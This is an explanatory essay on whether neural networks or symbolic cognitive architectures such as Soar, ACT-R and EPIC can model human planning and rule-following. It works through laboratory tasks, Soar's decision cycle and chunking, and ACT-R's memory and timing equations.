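# Can neural networks model planning and rule-following? The case for symbolic architectures such as Soar, and the evidence since

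## What is deliberate thought, and what would it mean for a model to capture it?

Deliberate thought is slow, goal-directed thinking, such as planning a sequence of actions, working through an unfamiliar instruction, or holding back a habit that doesn't suit the situation. Cognitive scientists have modelled it in two main ways. Symbolic models apply explicit if-then rules. Neural network models consist of many simple units joined by weighted connections, and they learn by adjusting the weights. *Production systems, neural networks, and hybrid models* (Marshall, 2009) describes how researchers long tended to adopt one approach or the other, treating them as rival views of the mind. Many who preferred rules held that networks could explain how people see and move, but not how they think.

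A commuter arrives at a station and finds her usual line marked CLOSED. She reads the word in a fraction of a second, almost involuntarily, even while a friend is talking to her. To work out another route, she has to stop listening to the friend. She recalls other lines, imagines changing at one station and then at the next, notices that this leaves her on the wrong side of the river, and starts again while remembering what she has ruled out.

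Norman and Shallice's *Attention to Action* (1980) lists the kinds of task that seem to need deliberate attention: planning and decisions, troubleshooting, new or poorly learned actions, dangerous or technically difficult ones, and those that require overcoming a strong habit or temptation. It proposes that most other actions can run automatically. However, *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* (Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers, 2014) suggests that automatic and deliberate processes may be the ends of a continuum, because practice gradually makes deliberate processes automatic.

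### What a neural network computes

A unit in a neural network does one small sum. It multiplies each input by the weight on that connection, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a function *f* that squeezes it into a fixed range, here 0 to 1:

output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Suppose a unit should respond to the letter T, and its three inputs signal a bar at the top, a closed loop and an upright stem. The weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.4, and the bias is −1. A T has a bar and a stem but no loop, so the sum is 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, which the usual S-shaped function turns into an output of about 0.55. The correct output is 1, so the error is 0.45. A simple learning rule changes each weight by the error times the input times a step size, say 0.5. The bar and stem weights and the bias each rise by about 0.22, and the loop weight doesn't change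 because no loop was present. The same letter now gives an output of about 0.71.

Larger networks stack such units in layers, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to the error at the output. A recurrent network also feeds its activity back into itself, so past inputs affect its current activity.

Such a network stores what it has learned in its weights, which usually change a little at a time over many examples. This seems about right for reading, since the commuter has seen the word CLOSED thousands of times, but she has never practised the new route. People also don't need hundreds of corrections to follow an instruction. Someone who has been sorting cards by colour and is asked to sort by shape instead does so on the next card.

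### Five tasks from the laboratory

Psychologists study deliberate control with a small set of tasks, several of which set a habit against a rule. *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (Stroop, 1935) introduced the oldest one in common use. In one experiment, 70 students read colour names aloud. When the ink clashed with the word, such as "red" printed in blue, they took 2.3 seconds longer per hundred words than with black print, too small a difference to be reliable. In another, 100 students had to name the ink and ignore the word. They took an average of 63.3 seconds for a hundred coloured squares and 110.3 seconds for a hundred clashing words, 74 percent longer. The stronger habit, reading, therefore interfered with naming colours, with almost no interference in the other direction. Eight days of practice cut another group's naming times by about a third.

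In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the participant gets a deck of 128 cards, each showing one to four shapes in a single colour, and places every card with one of four key cards. The tester doesn't reveal whether to match by colour, number or shape, says only "correct" or "incorrect", and changes the rule without warning after ten correct cards in a row. Healthy people usually work out the change from the feedback. The neuropsychologist Brenda Milner gave the test to patients in Montreal before and after surgeons removed brain tissue, often to treat epilepsy. Kolb (2022), in *Brenda Milner*, reports that patients who lost tissue from the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, the dorsolateral region, completed 3.3 sorting categories on average before the operation and 1.4 after it. Patients who lost tissue towards the back of the brain went from 4.5 to 4.6. The frontal patients had normal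 IQs, and although they scored somewhat low before the operation, they scored much lower after it. Their typical error is perseveration, which means they keep sorting by the old rule even when told they are wrong.

In task-switching experiments, participants don't have to guess the rule, only change from one rule to another. Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues (2010) review this work in *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, using the term "task set" for the organisation of mental processes that lets a person act on one task's requirements and not another's. In a design that Rogers and Monsell introduced in 1995, a letter and a digit appeared together in one quarter of a screen. Participants judged whether the digit was odd or even when the pair was in the upper half, and whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant when it was in the lower half. The pair moved clockwise, so the task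 changed on every second trial. People were slower and made more errors just after each change, an effect called the switch cost, although both tasks were easy, the order was predictable and the position on the screen showed which task was due. Monsell (2003) reports in *Task switching* that time to prepare reduces the switch cost but does not eliminate it. He attributes it both to the lingering influence of the previous task and to the time needed to reconfigure the task set.

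The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle that tests planning. Disks are stacked on one of three pegs, from the largest at the bottom to the smallest at the top, and the solver must move the whole pile to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks means moving the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moving the largest, then putting the smaller ones back on top. The shortest solution therefore takes twice as many moves as for *n* − 1 disks, plus one, or 2ⁿ − 1 in total. Three disks take 7 moves, four take 15 and five take 31. Healthy volunteers get better with repetition, as *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* reports for the five-disk version.

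Tim Shallice devised the Tower of London in 1982 to study planning in patients with frontal damage. Three coloured balls sit on pegs that hold one, two and three balls, and the solver must turn one arrangement into another in the fewest moves. Problems generally get harder as the minimum number of moves rises. *Development of an Adaptive Computer-Aided Soft Sensor Diagnosis System* points out that the best solution sometimes starts by moving away from the goal. These problems are awkward because a solver who always picks the move that seems to lead closest to the target gets stuck.

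The frontal lobes matter for most of these tasks. Norman and Shallice cite a 1974 study in which patients with frontal damage were the most impaired group on the Stroop test. They also cite clinical work in which such patients tended to start on a problem without first assessing the situation.

### The executive and the little man

One influential account of what the frontal lobes contribute began as a theory of memory. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked volunteers to reason, follow prose or learn word lists while holding irrelevant material in short-term memory. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) recall in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* that filling short-term memory to capacity impaired performance moderately, while lighter loads impaired it little or not at all. This implied that short-term storage was only part of working memory, the small store of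 information that people keep active for current use. Baddeley and Hitch called the other part the central executive, a limited-capacity component responsible for the control processes that demand attention.

They said little at first about how it worked. In Norman and Shallice's theory, every practised action has a schema, a stored procedure such as the one for braking a car. Each schema has an activation value, which rises when the surroundings match its triggering conditions or when a larger schema, such as driving, calls on it. Schemas that need the same resources inhibit one another, and one that passes its threshold takes control. This competition, which they call contention scheduling, needs no attention. It also goes wrong in familiar ways. Norman and Shallice quote a man who went to the garage to drive to work and found that he had put on his gardening boots and jacket.

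A supervisory attentional system sits above this. It influences action only by adding activation to some schemas and removing it from others, which is enough to let a weak or new action beat a habit. The theory explains with a single fault why patients with frontal lobe damage can be both rigid and distractible, which counts in its favour. Without the supervisory system, a patient perseverates when one habit is clearly strongest, and switches between actions when several schemas are about equally active.

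To choose which schema to boost, the supervisor would have to understand the goal, judge the situation and foresee consequences, which are the abilities the theory was supposed to explain. Critics call this the homunculus problem, after the Latin for "little man", because the theory puts a small person in the head to do the thinking. Norman and Shallice describe contention scheduling in almost enough detail to program it, but for the supervisor they mainly say when it steps in and what kind of influence it has.

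Verbruggen and colleagues argue that such theories may identify what is controlled without explaining how, and that splitting the executive into functions such as "inhibition" and "updating" has often just replaced one homunculus, or little man in the head, with several. Hitch and colleagues accept that their original concept was open to this criticism. They reply that it put control processes on the research agenda, and that each function researchers come to understand leaves less for a homunculus to do. That seems fair up to a point. The central executive is harmless as a marker for unfinished work, but it explains little until someone spells out the steps it goes through.

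### Why Newell placed thought above the neurons

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, wanted those steps written as a working program. With John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom he built Soar, in which thinking is the repeated choice of operators by if-then rules. He justified working at that level partly by how long different processes take. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) he sorted human activity into bands. In the neural band (he called it biological), a neuron takes about a millisecond to act and a small circuit about ten. The cognitive band runs from about a tenth of a second to about ten seconds and covers single choices and the short operations that people build from them. In the rational band, which runs from minutes to hours, one can predict much of what people do from their goals and knowledge alone.

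To deliberate is to bring knowledge to bear on a choice, and that knowledge is mostly stored elsewhere in the brain. Newell called the internal token that gives access to it a symbol. Fetching knowledge, comparing options and settling on one takes several steps, and a single circuit has time in its ten milliseconds for little more than one local reaction. The fastest deliberate act therefore needs about a tenth of a second, which places deliberation in the cognitive band. Newell also argued that cognition is less constrained over longer time spans. This could be a reason to study neurons, where the constraints are tight, or a reason to leave them to others, as symbolic modellers mostly did.

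The timing argument is good evidence that a thought takes many neural steps, but much weaker evidence that those steps carry out if-then rules, because a recurrent network that cycles its activity ten times before settling also takes a tenth of a second.

Newell also argued from flexibility. People can take up almost any task, including ones that nothing in their past prepared them for, and he concluded that the mind must manipulate symbols as a program manipulates variables. Supporters of this view held that weighted sums work well for recognising a face or catching a ball, which involves weighing many graded cues at once and improves with repetition. They thought rules with variables suited deliberate thought, because it goes one step at a time, follows instructions immediately and applies the same rule to things it has never met. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009) left neural network approaches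 out of *Cognitive architectures*, their survey of systems meant to support every kind of task a mind can do, because "they have not demonstrated the broad functionality" expected of such systems.

Some network modellers already disagreed. *Biologically based computational models of high-level cognition* (O'Reilly, 2006) reviewed models of the prefrontal cortex and described networks that hold information in on-or-off states and use gates to control when it is updated, both basic features of digital computers.

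### Three meanings of "capture"

Some of this dispute comes from the word "capture", which can mean at least three things. A model may *perform the task*, such as solving a puzzle or following a new rule. It may *reproduce human behaviour*, taking longer where people take longer, making the same mistakes and, when the relevant part is damaged, failing as patients with brain damage do. Or it may *explain the mechanism*, so that its internal steps correspond to those in a person.

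A model can perform a task well without reproducing how people do it. A few lines of code can solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi in 31 moves, the minimum, every time. But such a program describes people poorly, because it never takes a wrong turn or improves with practice. Soar's best-known success, simulating fighter pilots for military training exercises, was also a success of performance. Langley and colleagues note that work on Soar emphasised what the system could do over how closely it fit measurements of human behaviour. They credit accurate fits to human reaction times and error rates to ACT-R, a rival architecture that combines if-then rules with numerical quantities governing memory and choice.

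Conversely, a model can match human data on recall but be unable to perform a task that takes deliberate thought. Hitch and colleagues built a neural network of the part of working memory that holds speech sounds. It reproduced the known effects of word length and of similar-sounding words, and made the kinds of ordering errors that people make. But Hitch and colleagues acknowledge that models of this sort lack any central executive control, and need extra assumptions to apply to reasoning or mental arithmetic.

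Mechanism is the hardest to establish, because different mechanisms can produce the same numbers. In task-switching experiments, for example, the switch cost alone cannot be used to distinguish active control from memory retrieval. Schmidt, Liefooghe and De Houwer (2020), in *An Episodic Model of Task Switching Effects*, account for many task-switching findings with a model that stores and retrieves memories of earlier trials and has no executive. Longman (2020), in *A Small Platoon of Idiots Have Been Allowed to Flourish*, replied that the model would have difficulty explaining eye-tracking results on where people direct their attention when the task changes, which active control explains easily.

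## How does Soar plan and follow rules?

Soar treats thinking as a search through possible situations. Newell had worked on this idea with the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon since the 1950s, and Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, trace Soar back to the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, could work on any problem that a programmer stated as a starting situation, a goal and a set of allowed actions. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If that action wasn't yet possible, making it possible became a subgoal. Similarly, a commuter who needs to cross a river might think of a train line that crosses it, remember that the line leaves from another station, and then work out how to get to that station. Newell and Simon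 called this method means-ends analysis, and they compared the program's steps with transcripts of people thinking aloud as they solved the same problems.

Soar searches a problem space, which consists of states and operators that turn one state into another. Laird and colleagues illustrate this with the eight puzzle, a three-by-three board with eight numbered tiles and one gap. Each arrangement of the tiles is a state, and each operator slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. The board shows only the current arrangement, so the solver has to generate any others by making moves, either on the board or mentally.

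Soar's designers applied this scheme to all goal-directed activity, including routine tasks. In their view, routines and puzzles differ only in how much the solver knows. Someone who already knows the right operator at every step still moves through a problem space but doesn't have to search it.

### Why symbols?

In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) argue from human flexibility to symbols in the mind. They reason that the universal computer is the one well-understood kind of mechanism with such open-ended flexibility. It is a fixed machine that can carry out any procedure, given a description of the procedure and enough memory. They consider it a natural hypothesis that the mind gets its flexibility in the same way.

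A universal machine can't gather all the knowledge it needs before it starts, because it would have to do the computation to know exactly what that knowledge is. It therefore needs a way to get from the material it is working on to relevant material stored elsewhere, and Newell's symbols provide this access. When the commuter reads CLOSED on a sign, the word gives her access to what she knows about the other lines, which she wasn't thinking about a moment earlier. In Soar, the conditions of a rule provide the access. When a pattern in working memory matches them, Soar retrieves the rule's contents.

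Newell called such a machine a physical symbol system, and in *Physical symbol systems* (1980) he proposed that humans are such systems. He thought the idea was as important to cognitive science as evolution is to biology. The linguist Robert Port, who collected these remarks for a course, thought they showed that Newell had committed to the idea before he had the evidence for it (Port, *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*).

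The argument establishes that flexible thought needs some way to fetch distant knowledge on demand, but it is weaker on which mechanism does this. Newell and colleagues count the idealised neural networks of McCulloch and Pitts among their universal machines, so the argument can't by itself favour if-then rules over networks. They also acknowledge that real people have finite memories and finite lives, and that no theory covers machines that are only approximately universal. It is an open question how much of this apparatus a creature needs if it is very flexible but not universal.

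### One turn of the decision cycle

A Soar agent has a working memory, which describes its current situation and goals, and a long-term store of rules. It runs by repeating a short cycle, which *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes in detail. For example, suppose the agent is sorting cards, and the four key cards show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The instruction is to match by colour, and the next card shows three red circles.

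1. *Input.* Perception adds a description of the card to working memory: three, red, circle.
2. *Elaboration.* Every rule whose conditions match working memory fires, all in parallel, and what these rules add may cause others to fire. Some simply draw conclusions, for instance that the new card and the first key card have the same colour. Proposal rules put forward operators, here "place the card under this key card", once for each of the four keys. Evaluation rules then compare the proposals. One might read: if the instruction names a dimension, and the card and a key card agree on that dimension, then placing the card there is best. The phase ends when no more rules fire.
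3. *Selection.* A fixed procedure reads the preferences that the rules have created and picks one operator, here the one for the red triangle.
4. *Application.* Rules that match the chosen operator fire and change working memory, in this case by adding a command to move the hand.
5. *Output.* The command goes to the motor system, and the cycle starts again.

A preference is a small data structure that evaluates an operator. It can mark an operator as acceptable, rejected, best or worst, or rank it as better than, worse than or equal to another. It can also carry a number, the reward the agent expects from choosing that operator. The selection procedure combines these preferences and contains no knowledge of cards or any other task.

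Most earlier rule-based systems chose and fired one rule per cycle, so each rule was in effect an action. Soar's rules instead serve as advice, and many can apply to one choice. Soar withdraws a rule's advice when the rule's conditions no longer hold. For example, if a rule proposes that a robot move forward while the path is clear, the proposal disappears as soon as an obstacle comes into range. Changes that an operator makes in the application phase, however, stay until something else changes them.

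Newell and colleagues estimated that one cycle takes roughly 100 milliseconds in human thought and one rule firing about 10 milliseconds. Later modellers have usually taken a cycle to be about 50 milliseconds.

### What happens when the rules don't settle the matter

The cycle can stall when the agent doesn't know enough. Laird distinguishes three kinds of stall, which he calls impasses. In the first, no rule proposes an operator. In the second, rules propose several operators, but the preferences contradict one another or don't favor one over the rest. In the third, the agent selects an operator that no rule can carry out, or that takes a while to finish. Other descriptions divide the cases more finely. The review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), for example, lists ties, conflicts, rejections and missing choices.

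When an impasse arises, Soar creates a substate, a new workspace whose goal is to supply the missing knowledge. The same decision cycle runs inside it, with its own proposals and preferences and with access to everything in the original state. If another impasse arises there, Soar creates a further substate below it, and so on. The agent continues to perceive the world throughout. In Laird's example, a person removes all but one of several blocks while the agent is working out which to pick up. The agent then has only one operator to choose, so the impasse ends and Soar deletes the substate along with its unfinished reasoning.

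This is a real advance on a central executive that simply decides. In Soar, no component that understands the task controls the rules. A fixed procedure uses preferences to choose the next step, and when it can't choose, Soar treats the choice as a new problem and works on it with the same rules and procedure. This may not entirely remove the need for a homunculus, a little man in the head who makes the decisions, because someone still has to put the knowledge into the rules.

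### Planning the Tower of Hanoi

In the three-disk puzzle, all the disks start on the left peg and the goal is to move them to the right peg. Only the smallest disk can move at first, either to the middle peg or to the right. Soar's proposal rules suggest an operator for each move, but no rule ranks the two operators, so they tie.

Soar comes with a set of general-purpose rules for such cases, 52 of them in the version that Laird and colleagues described. When candidates tie and the agent has no better way to choose, it tries each one on an imagined copy of the situation, evaluates the result, and converts the evaluations into preferences. The kind of search this produces depends on what else the agent knows. Suppose it has rules that count moves and rank shorter routes higher. It then finds that moving the small disk to the right leaves six moves to go, while moving it to the middle leaves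 seven, because the quickest way on from there starts by moving the same disk to the right. The agent creates a preference for the right peg, which breaks the tie. The substate then disappears, and the agent moves the real disk.

The imagined board presents choices of its own. Once the small disk is on the right, three moves are legal: the small disk can go back to the left or on to the middle, or the medium disk can go to the middle. These tie as well, which opens a substate within the substate. Moving the medium disk leaves five moves and each of the others leaves seven. The seven moves of the whole solution are:

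| Move | Disk | From | To | Moves left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | left | right | 6 |
| 2 | medium | left | middle | 5 |
| 3 | small | right | middle | 4 |
| 4 | large | left | right | 3 |
| 5 | small | middle | left | 2 |
| 6 | medium | middle | right | 1 |
| 7 | small | left | right | 0 |

Soar also learns from the search, through a mechanism called chunking. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and collects the facts about the original situation that those rules relied on. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Here the new rule is roughly "if the goal is to move a three-disk tower from the left peg to the right, no disk has moved yet, and the small disk could go to the right or the middle, then prefer the right." The next time the agent meets this position, the rule fires during elaboration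 and no impasse occurs. Deeper substates produce rules for later positions in the same way, so an agent may search for a long time before its first move and then make the other six without pausing.

A chunk is only useful if it has the right conditions. With four disks, the small disk has to go to the middle peg first, so a rule for the first move that left out the size of the tower would be wrong for some towers. Laird and colleagues admitted that the 1987 program sometimes learned rules that were too general and could not recover when it did. Laird reports that a complete redesign of chunking now ensures that each new rule is correct relative to the reasoning behind it.

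This method solves puzzles, but it is more doubtful as a description of how people plan. Johnson (1997), in *Control in Act-R and Soar*, compared Soar with its main rival, ACT-R, on this puzzle. Given only the legal moves and a test for success, ACT-R quickly picks a move and makes it. Soar, given the same knowledge and its general-purpose rules, searches ahead exhaustively, following each imagined line of moves to its end before trying another, until it finds a solution. The puzzle has only 27 possible arrangements with three disks, but 59,049 with ten. Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) confirms that Soar's working memory has no size limit, whereas a person imagining even four or five moves ahead soon loses track. Johnson and two colleagues had written replacement rules in 1994 that look only a little way ahead, but nobody had properly tested whether Soar planned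 as people do when using them.

### Following a new instruction

In the card-sorting example, the evaluation rule refers to whatever dimension the instruction specifies, not to colour in particular. If the experimenter says "now sort by shape", one entry in working memory changes from colour to shape. On the next cycle, the same rule matches the key card with the four blue circles, and the preference for the red triangle lapses because its conditions no longer hold. The agent sorts the very next card correctly without retraining or any change to its rules, because the variable in the evaluation rule takes a new value.

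The agent must first understand the sentence, using further rules. In Laird's account, these rules pick out the words, retrieve their meanings from semantic memory (a long-term store of facts), and assemble a command in working memory. If the agent then selects an operator such as "fetch" but has no rules to carry it out, a substate results in which it can break the action into steps: recall where the object is, go there, pick it up, and come back. Those steps may come from stored instructions that the agent looks up one at a time. Chunking then turns the outcome into rules, so with practice the agent carries out the action quickly instead of interpreting it step by step.

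Rosie, a Soar agent under development since 2011, learns whole tasks this way from a human teacher. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, Sudoku and river-crossing problems. The teacher explains the goal, the legal actions and special terms such as "captured" in restricted English, and Rosie generalises from a single lesson. Soar has thus demonstrated an ability that supporters of symbolic models thought neural networks lacked.

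People are slower on the first trial after a rule switch than on the second, a delay called the switch cost. Newell and colleagues point out that Soar can change course at any decision if new preferences outweigh the old, so its difficulty is staying focused. Soar's basic cycle doesn't produce a switch cost, so a modeller has to find another source for one. Bryan Stearns took up this kind of problem with PROPS, a Soar agent that starts from descriptions of rules and converts them into efficient procedures through practice. According to Laird, its practice reproduces human learning curves, and Stearns applied it to several task-switching experiments, mental arithmetic and text editing.

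### What Soar agents have done, and who wrote the rules

By 1987 Soar had solved most of the standard small puzzles of artificial intelligence, including the Tower of Hanoi, and had reproduced about a quarter of R1, an industrial program that configured Digital Equipment Corporation computers. The largest Soar systems were built for military training. TacAir-Soar, developed between 1992 and 1997, simulated the pilots of jets and propeller planes, and a companion system, RWA-Soar, flew helicopters. Together they could fly all of the United States' tactical air missions in simulation without human control. They changed missions and command structure in mid-flight and communicated in standard military language. Soar's decision cycle and its substates let one program react within a fraction of a second while pursuing a plan that takes an hour, as a pilot must.

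TacAir-Soar has more than 8,000 rules, which its builders wrote. The oldest complaint about Soar is that people have to supply its knowledge, and its designers conceded the point early. Laird and colleagues say the eight-puzzle program needs seven rules to state the task and two more to make the search less aimless, and that this knowledge "is simply posited" until Soar can acquire it from outside. When a system like TacAir-Soar flies well, it is hard to tell how much of its performance is due to the architecture and how much to the people who interviewed pilots and wrote down what they knew.

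Soar's defenders can fairly reply that an architecture was never meant to contain the knowledge. Newell and colleagues hold that behaviour depends on the architecture, the person's goals, the task and what the person knows. Human pilots also acquire most of what they know from other people. Chunking and Rosie show that an agent can add to its own rules. But Rosie starts with hand-written rules for language and for learning, and Laird says that without close human guidance it doesn't get very far. He gives Soar a "no" for common sense and for a sense of self, and writes that after 40 years "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". Language models may now take over some of the rule-writing. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to turn ordinary language into Soar rules, and *CogRec* (2025) consults one whenever its agent reaches an impasse.

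### How well does it match people?

Some Soar models fit human data closely. In the Remote Associates Test, people see three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and try to find a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). Jule Schatz's Soar model searches a large network of word associations, and its performance accounts for 98 percent of the variation in how hard people find the problems. However, this result provides little evidence about planning, because it depends on semantic memory, where recently used items and items linked to the current context are easier to retrieve. Soar's developers adopted this mechanism from ACT-R.

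Soar has had more difficulty modelling how people choose between options. Johnson discusses an experiment by Marsha Lovett and John Anderson in which people had to make a stick of a given length from sticks of three sizes. With sticks of 1, 2 and 10 and a target of 5, one can build up (2 + 2 + 1) or cut down (10 − 2 − 2 − 1). People tend to start with whichever stick brings them closer to the target, here the 2. They also favour the strategy that has worked for them before, even when its first stick leaves them further from the target, and their probability of choosing each strategy varies by degrees. ACT-R predicts this pattern because it keeps a record of each rule's success and adds some random noise. The Soar of the 1990s kept no such record and chose at random only between operators it rated equally good. A modeller could have programmed it to count successes and failures, but Johnson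 thought it unlikely that people deliberately keep count.

Soar has since begun adjusting its numeric preferences according to reward. When its other preferences leave several operators to choose from, the agent picks one at random, with odds that depend on the numeric preferences. This supplies both the randomness and the record of past success, but it is also a different theory of choice from the one Johnson criticised.

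### Could any result count against Soar?

Shallice, whose supervisory system and Tower of London were discussed earlier, sharply criticized Soar. In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, Cooper and Shallice (1995) called its methodological foundations "insecure" and found it "ill specified" as a psychological theory. They argued that Newell had not avoided the problems of the grand theories of the 1930s, which also tried to explain a great deal at once, and had not solved the problem of irrelevant specification. A program needs thousands of details before it will run, most of which have nothing to do with psychology, and it is often unclear which parts are the theory. They also judged that Soar did not stand up to close scrutiny against the experimental evidence.

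The problem is worst for deliberate thought. If a Soar model of planning fails to match people, its builder can change the rules and leave the architecture alone. Newell and colleagues admitted that, for a complex task, the architecture and the task together don't determine the sequence of mental steps nearly well enough to predict it.

Soar can be tested on tasks so fast that its rules have no room to vary. In an experiment by Saul Sternberg, people see a short list of letters, then a single letter, and say whether it was on the list. With three letters this takes about 520 milliseconds, and each extra letter adds about 40 milliseconds, whether or not the single letter was on the list. If one Soar decision takes around 100 milliseconds, the agent can't be choosing an operator for each letter, so the comparison has to happen within one decision, through one to three rule firings per letter.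 Elaboration runs until no rule has anything left to add, which would explain why people seem to check the whole list even after finding a match.

This answer is good as far as it goes, since a reliable rate of 5 milliseconds per letter would have contradicted the model. But it shows that Soar is easiest to refute on tasks that involve the least deliberation. For the Tower of Hanoi, which takes people minutes, most of the explanation still depends on rules that the modeller chose. Soar itself has also changed. In 1989 one of its distinguishing claims was that a single rule memory held all long-term knowledge. By 2022 it had separate memories for facts and past episodes, numeric learning from reward, and a system for mental imagery. It is normal in science to revise a theory in light of evidence, and several of these changes made Soar more like people. But they also mean that a failed prediction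 has tended to lead to a new version of Soar without settling whether the old one was wrong.

### Nothing about neurons

Soar, a program written in C and C++, makes no claim about how the brain carries out its cycle. Laird states the underlying hypothesis that there are enough regularities above the level of neurons to capture how the mind functions. Newell and colleagues compared the case to computers, where very different circuits can support the same software, and noted that researchers had already found many physical ways to build a symbol system. They accepted that neural tissue must have shaped the human symbol system, but left the study of how to others. Anderson, by contrast, required the mechanisms of ACT-R to be ones that something like neurons could compute.

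Leaving out neurons is reasonable for studying whether a machine can plan, or even how long people take, but it is a greater limitation for studying how the brain plans. Soar has no component that represents the part of the frontal lobes that Milner's patients lost, so her card-sorting results are not evidence for or against it. A modeller could make a Soar agent perseverate by deleting the rules that respond to the word "incorrect", but the theory would not explain why damage to that part of the frontal lobes, rather than further back in the brain, should remove those particular rules.

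## Does deliberate thought need a central executive?

Soar has no central executive, because it turns any choice that its rules can't settle into a new problem. Other modellers who used if-then rules also wanted to do without one, but they disagreed about what should do its job. They argued over whether every step of thought must pass through a single narrow channel, and whether the mind has a special store for goals or keeps them with its other memories. Both questions have effects on timing that researchers can measure in milliseconds.

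### ACT-R: one rule at a time

ACT-R comes from John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes a set of modules that work in parallel: one for vision, one for the hands, one for retrieving facts from memory and one for keeping track of the current goal. Each module has at least one buffer, a slot that holds a single item, such as the object a person is attending to or the fact she has just remembered. The rules can respond only to what is in the buffers. On each cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds, only one rule fires out of all those whose conditions match the buffers. It changes a buffer or sends a request to a module.

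Suppose someone sees the numbers 64 and 36. She could add them, subtract them or dial them on a phone, and the numbers alone don't determine which she does. If the goal buffer holds the intention to add, only rules for adding match. One of these rules requests the sum of 4 and 6 from memory. When 10 arrives in the retrieval buffer, another rule records the 0 and the carried 1 in the goal buffer and moves on to the tens.

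When several rules match, ACT-R fires the one with the highest utility, *PG − C*. *P* is the estimated probability that the rule will lead to the goal, *G* is the value of the goal, and *C* is the expected cost, usually in time. Random noise perturbs the utilities. Anderson and colleagues applied the formula to an experiment in which people guessed which of two lights would come on. One light came on 90 percent of the time, so the best policy was always to guess that one. The model learns *P* from its successes and failures, and it would settle at guessing that light 86 percent of the time. People in many such experiments also roughly match the odds.

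Soar's designers did not link these steps to parts of the brain, but Anderson's group proposed where they happen. They assign the choice of rule to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and the goal buffer to the dorsolateral part of the frontal lobes, which Milner's card-sorting patients had lost. In a scanning study, participants made one Tower of Hanoi move every 16 seconds, and activity in the dorsolateral region reflected the number of subgoals each move required. Activity in two other regions did too, and Anderson and colleagues accept that the brain may not keep the goal in one place.

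### How a memory comes back

Much of ACT-R's timing depends on its memory module. Each stored fact has an activation:

*A* = *B* + Σ *WⱼSⱼ*

*B* is the base level, which rises each time the person uses the fact and falls as time passes. It equals ln(Σ *t*^−0.5), where each *t* is the time since one past use. The items in the current goal supply the rest. *Wⱼ* is the share of attention that item *j* receives, and *Sⱼ* is the strength of its link to the fact. That strength is a constant *S* minus the logarithm of the number of facts linked to the item, so an item linked to many facts helps less with each of them.

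Activation sets both the speed and the reliability of retrieval:

time = *F* e^(−*A*)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*A* − *τ*)/*s*))

*F* converts activation into time, *τ* is a threshold, and *s* is the noise level, usually about 0.4. At *s* = 0.4, the model retrieves a fact 73 percent of the time if its activation is 0.4 above the threshold, and 27 percent of the time if it is 0.4 below.

In a 1985 experiment, participants spent ten days learning to recognise sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Some people and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. Anderson and colleagues set *S* to 1.5 and split attention equally between "hippie", "in" and "park". The sum can omit "in", because it helps every sentence equally and the value of *F* makes up for the omission. If the hippie and the park each appear in one sentence, each adds ⅓ × 1.5 = 0.5. On the first presentation *B*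 is 0, so *A* is 1 and retrieval takes 890 × e^(−1) = 327 milliseconds. Reading the words and pressing a key take another 597 milliseconds, for a total of 924.

If the hippie and the park each appear in three sentences, the link strength drops to 1.5 − ln 3 = 0.40 and *A* to 0.27. Retrieval then takes 681 milliseconds and the response 1,278. *B* grows as half the logarithm of the number of presentations, so after 25 presentations each retrieval takes a fifth as long, and the response times fall to 662 milliseconds for the easy sentences and 733 for the hard ones. Participants were also slower when a person or place appeared in more sentences, but after practice they recognised those sentences faster than they had first recognised the easy ones. The correlation between model and data was 0.986. Only *F* and the 597 milliseconds were estimated from these data, and neither affects the correlation.

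### Doing two things at once

Suppose a participant hears a tone and shortly afterwards sees a circle. She says whether the tone was high or low, then presses a key to show where the circle is. If the circle comes a second after the tone, she presses the key about as fast as she would with no tone. As the gap shrinks, her response to the circle slows, and at short gaps each millisecond cut adds about a millisecond to her response time. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. A natural explanation is that people can choose only one response at a time, so the choice of key must wait for the choice of word. The whole sequence takes less time than the two tasks done separately, so seeing and moving can overlap.

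David Meyer and David Kieras rejected the queue. In their architecture, EPIC (Executive-Process Interactive Control), every rule that matches fires on every cycle, so people can choose several responses at once. The eyes, hands and voice are the only bottlenecks. Meyer and Kieras attribute the delay to strategy. Participants have to answer the tone first, so they choose the key early and wait to press it until the spoken answer is under way. *Précis to A Practical Unified Theory of Cognition and Action* (Meyer and Kieras, 1997) reports that EPIC models account well for refractory-period data and for work in aircraft cockpits. EPIC's executive consists of ordinary rules that lock and unlock tasks, and the modeller writes them for each combination of tasks.

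Eric Schumacher, Meyer, Kieras and colleagues tested the idea by making the key press harder to choose. A circle appeared in one of four positions, and the fingers matched the positions either in order or in a scrambled order. Scrambling slowed responses by about 90 milliseconds when the gap after the tone was long, but by about 40 when it was shortest. If people could not start choosing the key until they had dealt with the tone, the full delay should have appeared at every gap. If they choose the key while holding the response back, some of the extra choosing time overlaps with the wait and does not delay the response.

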